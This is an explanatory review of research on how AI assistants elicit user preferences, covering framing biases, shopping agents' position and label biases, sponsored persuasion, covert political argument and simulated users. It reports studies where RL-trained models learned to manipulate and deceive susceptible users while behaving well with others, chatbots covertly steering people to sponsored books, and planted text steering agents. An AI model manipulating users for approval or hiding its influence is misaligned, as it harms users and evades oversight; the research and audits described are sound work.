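In a 1988 experiment, Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked people to choose between job offers from colleges. Some participants read a neutral list, while others read that they already worked at one of the colleges. People chose a college more often when it was their current employer, a tendency now known as status quo bias.

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, repeated this and five other classic experiments with 1,648 people and a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini. The bias in the college question was weaker than in the original experiment, but still large enough to raise a college's share of choices from 50% to between 72% and 77%. A question about dividing a budget showed a similar bias, while one about investments showed none. An assistant that opens with "shall I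 book your usual hotel?" may therefore get a different answer from one that lists the same hotels without comment.

Before each choice, the chatbot interviewed the participant about their preferences on an unrelated subject, such as music. Some interviews asked easy yes-or-no questions. Others required people to compare performers by fee, rating and number of shows, and to do sums. Two of the framing effects were much stronger after the demanding interviews. In a problem about two plans for fighting a deadly disease, the wording had an effect equivalent to a move from 50% to 60% after an easy interview, and from 50% to 83% after a hard one. Few shopping conversations are that taxing, but the result suggests that a long interview can make later answers less reliable.

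Changing only the wording can also shift people's ratings. In a survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing, but their average ratings differed by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. The survey is far too small to show how large such shifts usually are.

Asking users to confirm that an assistant has understood them is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, surveyed 1,800 people. For a third of them, a chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked whether it had chosen correctly. Depending on the question, people confirmed 92% to 96% of its categories, while human coders agreed with only 61% to 91%.

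The gap was largest for news sources, where people confirmed 93% of the chatbot's categories and the coders accepted 61%. If the coders were right, a person's yes raised the probability that a category was correct from 61% to at most about 65%. People know better than coders what they meant, so some of the gap may come from the coders' mistakes. But people chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders chose it 10% to 40% of the time, which suggests that many people accepted a category that didn't fit. The chatbot was based on GPT-3. A current model would misread fewer answers, but people might be just as ready to agree with its mistakes.

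Human interviewers learn to avoid leading questions. *SparkMe* (2026), which presents an AI interviewer for research, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, presupposes something or evaluates the person's answer. By that standard, an assistant asks a leading question if it explains tread depth to a novice hiker before asking about it. But someone who is still forming a preference needs the new content. The assistant can't avoid influencing the hiker, though it can mention that deep treads also have drawbacks.

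### When the agent's own taste fills the gaps

A user who tells an agent only to buy toothpaste leaves it to decide how much a better rating is worth. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how agents make such decisions on a mock shopping page. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels at random. They then fitted the logit formula to the choices of three models. Because the labels were random, differences in product quality can't explain the labels' effects. The table shows the effects on a product that an agent would otherwise have picked 10% of the time.

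| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The fitted weights also show how much more the agents would pay for a better rating. GPT-4.1's weight on ratings was 8.3 per star, and its weight on the logarithm of the price was −1.612. An extra tenth of a star therefore added 0.83 to a product's utility, and the price had to rise by a factor of exp(0.83 / 1.612) = 1.67 to cancel that out. This made GPT-4.1 indifferent between a $12 toothpaste rated 4.5 and a $20 one rated 4.6. The same tenth of a star was worth about a third more money to Claude Sonnet 4 and a quarter more to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and many shoppers would disagree with all three trade-offs.

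Unlike a rating, a product's position on the page need not contain any information about the product. Yet moving a product from the second row to the first offset about a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced this effect. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, so users can correct some of an agent's biases by stating a preference.

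Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, found the same thing when 12 mostly older models each chose among five hotels for different kinds of traveller. The models were most sensitive to price when choosing for a family on a budget, and gave environmental certificates the most weight when choosing for a couple who cared about the environment. On average, a certificate raised a hotel's chance of selection by 11.6 percentage points. Certificates were the third most important feature, after rating and price, and mattered more than they do in studies of human travellers. Being listed first helped a hotel about as much as a price cut of $12 a night.

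The explanations would have given a user only a partly accurate account of how the models chose. The models cited the hotel's brand more often than its tiny influence justified, and they acted on list position without mentioning it.

Agents that deal with other agents may also favour whoever answers first. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents exchanged messages with the agents of restaurants and contractors. Every model they tested for this bias chose the first proposal it received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Unlike on the mock shopping page, the order of search results made little difference to the strongest models, perhaps because they had only three businesses to compare.

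When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more options received more early proposals from unsuitable businesses and accepted them too readily.

Newer models still have these biases. In a poster for a revised version of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and report that sponsored labels still make a product less likely to be chosen and endorsements from the shop still make it more likely.

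Longer reasoning seems to make models less sensitive to a product's position in a list. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when models reasoned little. Longer reasoning seems to help less against promotional text. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), text planted in search results still steered Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when they reasoned at length.

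Some leanings also benefit the company that made the model. The newsletter Latent Space asked models from 2026 for recommendations in 161 product categories. Claude models tended to recommend Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and GPT models tended to recommend OpenAI's Codex, though GPT models sometimes recommended Claude. Each model's training data may have contained more text about its maker's products, so these results don't show that either company trained its models to promote them. In 28 categories, all the models had the same top recommendation, so a user who asked another model for a second opinion would mostly have received the same answer.

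### Why training on approval can reward steering

Suppose a streaming service trains its recommender to maximise the ratings a user gives over ten evenings. The user likes documentaries, but good ones are scarce, so the user rates those on offer 6 out of 10 on average. The user would rate game shows 2 at first. If the recommender offers only game shows, the user gets used to them after three evenings and rates them 9 from then on, but would then rate the documentaries only 3.

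| Ten evenings, scored by | Documentaries | Game shows |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings the user gives at the time | 60 | 3 × 2 + 7 × 9 = 69 |
| The user's original tastes | 60 | 20 |
| The user's tastes after the change | 30 | 90 |

The recommender earns more approval by changing the user's tastes than by serving them. This can happen without any plan to manipulate the user, because training favours whatever brings in higher ratings. Over six evenings documentaries would score higher, 36 to 33, so scoring a system over a shorter period reduces the reward for slowly changing tastes. But the system can still win approval within a single conversation, for example by overselling a product.

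In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a developer who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

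The experiment tested whether models would manipulate users for approval, but it did not test whether they could permanently change anyone's tastes. It also used simulated users, and real people may be harder to exploit. But the same incentive exists at any company that trains a model on its users' ratings.

### Sponsored suggestions in chat

Advertising can make it profitable to steer users even when steering doesn't increase their approval. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to the AI answers in its desktop search in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. An ad can appear beside an answer without affecting it, but an operator can also instruct a model to promote particular products.

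Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well this works on 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Each participant used either a search engine or a chatbot to pick a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book 20% of the time. The last column of the table gives the average share of the books participants named as promoted that really were, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

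| How participants met the sponsored books | Picked a sponsored book | Identified them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

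Placement alone made little difference, so the effect came mostly from what the chatbot wrote. The labels and the warning lowered the rate so little that chance could explain the change. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still much more persuasive than the search engine, and few people noticed. Participants in Project Deal also did not notice that weaker agents got them worse prices.

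The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers found no clear differences between them. Earlier models from the same companies had penalized products with a "Sponsored" label when acting as buyers. A model that penalizes sponsored products when it shops for a user may therefore still advertise when an operator tells it to.

The stakes were low because the book was free and the sponsored books, chosen at random, were as likely to be good as any others. A real advertiser might pay most to promote products that wouldn't sell on their merits. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that users could defeat sponsored recommendations in 12 models with a short prompt asking for a table. But this only helps users who suspect a problem or make a habit of asking.

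### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence on covert steering over a longer period comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided the participants at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally in the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

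The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, although a broader three-question measure showed a slight shift. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The difference is partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the covert group never saw a message about basic income. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The comparison also favours the open conversation, since the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. In an earlier test on the same platform, the effect of a conversation about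 social media shrank by about 40% within three weeks.

The covert chatbot also had a drawback for its operator, because its users were slightly more likely to find it biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The 1-point result is a reasonable guide to how far an assistant can steer purchases by dropping a brand name into conversations about other things, but a poor guide to what happens when a hiker asks which boots to buy. The hiker raised the subject, wants an answer, and may act on it within minutes, so the effect doesn't have to last. The hiker may also have no existing opinion about boots, while most people in the experiment started with a view on basic income, even if a loose one. In these ways, shopping is closer to the open conversation than to the covert campaign, and the e-book experiment suggests that a shopping assistant can be persuasive without most people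 noticing. However, shoppers can read reviews elsewhere and return the boots.

### Telling help from manipulation

All advice shapes preferences, as a company accused of steering its users could point out. Explaining tread depth to a hiker changes which boots they want, every list of hotels has to put one first, and people are often grateful for the influence. Influence alone therefore can't be the objection. A useful test has to distinguish explaining tread depth from promoting whichever boot earns the company the most.

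One such test is whether people stand by their choice after learning how the assistant influenced it. Salvi and colleagues came close to this. Participants could keep their book or take $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, and by 1.2 points in the search group.

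Most people who had kept their book stood by it, though roughly one in seven in the persuasion groups changed their minds. The share who kept their book fell just as much in the group that had seen the warning and labels from the start, so some people may have been reacting to the reminder rather than to discovering a hidden influence.

The larger problem is that a thorough enough change of taste passes this test. The viewer who has come to love game shows would happily keep watching them after hearing how it happened. Asking beforehand whether the user wants the change would reveal more. Someone who signs up for an opera course has agreed to let a teacher change their taste, but the viewer who loved documentaries did not agree to any such change.

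An auditor can also run a test that doesn't depend on users' feelings, by changing something that should make no difference to the user, such as the sponsor or the order of the list, and checking whether the recommendation changes. The e-book experiment did this by choosing the sponsored books at random. Its chatbot led people to a sponsored book 61% of the time, whereas a chatbot that only helped them find a book they liked would have done so about 20% of the time.

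Velez and colleagues propose similar audits for politics, in which outsiders send a chatbot the same prompts over time and watch for changes in its replies. To catch a model like the ones Williams and Carroll trained, the auditors would also have to write like the 2% of users it had learned to manipulate.

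## Whether results with simulated users hold for people

Most experiments on preference elicitation simulate users, much as an auditor does when writing to a chatbot in the voice of a vulnerable user. One reason is that a test may need thousands of conversations with many turns each. Another is that researchers can check an assistant's guesses only against known preferences, and people can't provide a complete list of theirs. Simulated users are also cheaper. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), conversations between paid participants and tutoring or writing assistants cost $5.33 or $6.50 each, depending on the task, while conversations with the best simulated users cost 9 or 10 cents.

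### Three kinds of simulated user

The simplest simulated user is a program that chooses by rule, using a fixed utility function, like the 624 travellers in Qiu and colleagues' flight experiment. The researcher can calculate what a perfect assistant would infer, so a low score shows a fault in the assistant's reasoning, but a high score shows only that the assistant can learn about users who follow the rule. When people took the place of the simulated travellers, they often didn't follow it.

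A language model with a written profile can also hold a conversation, so researchers can use it to test the assistant's questions. But they have to decide how forthcoming this simulated user will be. In *AcCoRD*, for example, the simulated user gives some preferences only when asked directly, and never several at once. Only a comparison with people can show whether such rules are realistic.

The third approach ties the simulated user to a real person's record, as Saracay and colleagues did by making a shopper's last purchase the target. This tests whether an assistant can find something that a real person chose, but the record doesn't make the simulator act like that person. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) compared models with 31,865 real shopping sessions and found that prompted models such as DeepSeek-R1 reproduced only 11.86% of the shoppers' actions. A small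 model reproduced 17.26% after fine-tuning.

### The same assistant with people and with simulators

One of the largest direct comparisons of simulated users with people covers customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers who wanted to change a flight or return an order. The agent, GPT-5.2, handled the same 165 tasks with these people and with 31 simulators. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, and the highest rate was 77.8%.

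Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The study used three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on five runs with a simulated user, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. The success rate with the American participants was 45.2%.

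Those averages are close, but the errors on particular tasks were large. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had completed in none of five attempts with the simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five. Some of the gap on the tasks it had never completed comes from selection, because a task that failed all five times partly through bad luck will tend to go better on the next attempt with any user.

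On the full set of 115 retail tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The agent's success rate also varied among people in ways that one simulated customer can't represent. It was 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

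Customers in these tasks have instructions that state what they want, so the agent has little to discover. Another experiment comes closer to preference elicitation. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could learn from a user's edits how to write summaries for an assigned audience, such as children. When GPT-4o also played the user, a single edited summary was enough for two learning methods to beat a version that did not learn.

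With people, one method showed no significant improvement over ten summaries. The other did show one, but only eight people used it, and they mostly just cut sentences. The researchers concluded that neither method helped. Only 30 of the 76 recruits remained after dropouts and exclusions, so the study is weak evidence about the methods. It is better evidence that a clear advantage in simulation can fail to appear with people.

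Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's Rufus, then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to build a "digital twin" of each from survey answers. A twin picked the same product as its person in 1.3% of cases. This is a harsh test on Amazon, where two people with the same taste could easily buy different monitors. The twins also clicked on more recommendations than people did and rarely mentioned frustrations, such as Rufus showing clothes for the wrong gender. But they rated their satisfaction with the product at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for people, so simulated users aren't more positive about everything.

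The most informative result for personalisation comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each person. The simulated users put the four models in the same overall order as the people did, but they picked the person's own favourite only 32.3% of the time, when guessing would score 25%. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, which suggests a rough ceiling for a simulator's score. A simulation like this may therefore identify the assistant that most people prefer, but it provides little evidence of whether an assistant has understood a particular person.

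### How simulated users behave

Zhou et al. and Kirk et al. both measured how the messages GPT-4o wrote as a simulated user differed from those people wrote. The percentages in the table come from the customer-service study, and the 1-to-10 scores come from *PRISM-X*.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
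| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |
| Flattery and easy agreement | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Natural, informal writing | 7.28 | 2.27 |

Several of these habits make preferences easier to learn. Simulated customers often open with a name, an email address and an order number, while a real customer might just ask for help with a return. A simulated user that repeats its profile gives the assistant the hidden preferences almost word for word. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests assistants on visual tasks, simulated users announced their next action in 23.8% of their remarks, compared with 1.3% for people.

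Simulated users are also more consistent. Gröner and Chiou found that GPT-4o's edits followed the assigned style more strongly and more uniformly than people's did, so one example was enough to learn it. A person who gets tired and accepts a mediocre summary gives much weaker evidence of their preferences.

Conversations with simulated users also tend to fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore spend too little time helping users who misunderstand or skip part of a request.

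### Training simulators on human conversations

Assistants are trained to be clear and helpful, so they are poorly prepared to play a vague and impatient customer. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to train UserLM-8b to write the user's messages. A GPT-4o assistant solved 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The drop alone doesn't show that UserLM-8b is realistic, because a simulator that garbled the task would also lower the score.

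*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 user simulators with real users from 10,000 conversations. It grouped the conversations by how the user behaved and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups, with 0 meaning no difference. Two matched sets of real users differed by about 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model, differed from real users by 0.25 on coding and 0.47 on writing.

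HumanLM-opinion, a trained simulator with 8 billion parameters, matched Gemini on coding. UserLM-8b had the best score on writing, 0.41, but it had been trained on the collection the test conversations came from. Training let small models compete with much larger ones, but most of the gap between simulated users and people remained.

The same two simulators did badly in the customer-service study. On Zhou and colleagues' index of resemblance to people, which runs from 0 to 100, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 and HumanLM-opinion 46.9, against 76.0 for the best general model and 92.7 for people compared with other people. The agent succeeded less often with all four trained simulators than with people, probably because the simulators struggled with the detailed role. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Sounding human isn't enough for a test of preference elicitation,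 because the simulated user must also keep to a set of hidden preferences for many turns.

More detailed profiles may help without any training. When Dou and colleagues added traits such as message length and how readily the user asks for clarification, the correlation between simulated and human ratings of assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. However, these figures compare averages over groups of conversations, not individual users. GPT-4o had also extracted the profiles from the conversations that the simulator was imitating, and the developer of a new service would not have such conversations.

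### Language models as judges

Many experiments also use a model to estimate how satisfied the user would be. These estimates can be wrong even when the conversation is real. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each person's profile and the four conversations that person had actually had, and it named the person's favourite 40.1% of the time. This was better than the 32.3% from fully simulated conversations, but far below the 68.8% rate at which people agreed with themselves.

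Part of the error came from the order of the options. In the fully simulated version, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as the best in 44.9% of cases and the one listed last in 7.2%. People did so in 24.1% and 28.6% of cases, respectively. Shuffling the order stops this bias from favouring one assistant overall, but it doesn't correct the judgement about any particular user.

People find it hard to judge someone else's satisfaction too. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), models given a description of the user agreed poorly with the user's own preferences, but they did about as well as other people. On choices between two options, agreement rose above 80% when the model reported high certainty. A developer could therefore use such a judge for high-certainty cases and ask users about the rest.

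*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) reports a similar difficulty. Human annotators' agreement with each other was 0.34 on the parties' satisfaction and 0.61 on the risk of a lawsuit, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models' agreement with the annotators on satisfaction ranged from 0.23 to 0.36.

LLM judges may also be too generous. In the customer-service study, GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher ratings than its real users did for human-likeness and willingness to use it again, though it judged task success slightly more strictly.

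Using one model family as assistant, user and judge could compound these errors, but no study seems to have varied all three roles systematically. The partial evidence is mixed. GPT-4o learned GPT-4o's editing style from one example, but could not learn a person's style that way. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that remember how users like to interact, Gemini-3.8-Flash gave two different scores that were within a point of each other in 90.0% of cases. The researchers warn that using the same model for both scores may explain some of the agreement. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour their own output, and that a panel of small models from different families can match human ratings better than one large model.

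Using models from the same family doesn't always make the assistant look better. Dou and colleagues checked five judges and found no sign that any favoured its own assistant. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, the GPT-4o agent did better with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer than with GPT-4o as the customer. The effect is easy to check by rerunning a test with a different model in one of the roles, as Choudhury and colleagues did with BED-LLM.

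### Which outcome to measure

An experiment can measure how much of the hidden preference the assistant recovered, how good the final choice was, how much effort it took, or how satisfied the user was. An assistant can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

Suppose a tenant scores flats on five things, with quiet worth 6 points and parking, a balcony, a lift and a bath worth 1 each. Assistant A asks about the four extras but not about noise. Assistant B asks only what was wrong with the tenant's last flat, and learns that it was noisy. Of the two flats available, one is quiet but has no extras, so it is worth 6, and the other has all four extras but faces a busy road, so it is worth 4.

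| Outcome | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recovered | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Value of the recommended flat | 4 | 6 |
| Questions asked | 4 | 1 |
| Satisfaction on the day of signing | 9 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |

A recovers more preferences, but B leads to a better choice. A also scores higher on satisfaction, because the tenant can see the balcony at once but won't hear the night buses until after moving in. A benchmark that counted recovered preferences would rank the worse adviser higher. Weighting each preference by its importance could avoid this, but nobody knows a real tenant's weights.

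Measures disagree in experiments with people too. In *PRISM-X*, people's ratings and the prices they said they would pay picked the same favourite model 72.3% of the time. Explicit preferences matched behaviour, such as which model someone wrote to first, only about 30% to 39% of the time. People also rated more flattering models higher, even after the researchers controlled for reply length. In the customer-service study, of the conversations that the automatic score had marked as failures, users considered 70.6% successful. In Project Deal's survey, people rated the deals of weaker and stronger agents as equally fair despite the difference in price.

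Effort is also hard to interpret. Gröner and Chiou's participants tended to rate a summary lower when they changed more of it, but the correlation was only −0.32. Someone who changes nothing may like the summary or may have stopped reading. People also don't treat every question as a burden. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated methods that rely on their explicit judgements 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer their preferences without asking.

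### A convincing human study

A good test would recruit people who already intend to buy something they will use every day, such as a desk chair, and randomly assign them to one of three groups. In the first group, the assistant interviews people and then recommends a chair. In the second, the same model recommends one from the first request alone. In the third, it interviews people but recommends a chair without using their answers. If the first group does no better than the third, the answers aren't improving the choice, even if people like being asked. The researchers would have to tell everyone beforehand that the assistant might not use their answers.

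Participants should spend some of their own money and keep the chair. Kirk and colleagues, whose participants named only hypothetical prices, also call for experiments with real stakes. Two months later, the researchers could ask participants how often they use the chair and offer to swap it for their second choice for free. Many people will keep the chair out of habit, but that should affect all three groups about equally.

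The researchers should name the main outcome in advance, and the share of people who keep their chair is a reasonable choice. The results should include people who abandon the interview, because otherwise an interview that drives away impatient users would look better than it is. If 70% of one group and 80% of another would keep the chair, the study needs about 290 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The three groups would total nearly 900 people, far more than the 30 or 40 in the smaller studies above. Participants should vary in age and dialect.

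Simulated users would still help in choosing which interview to test. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order. The researchers could likewise run all three conditions with simulated buyers first and publish the predicted difference before the first chair is delivered.
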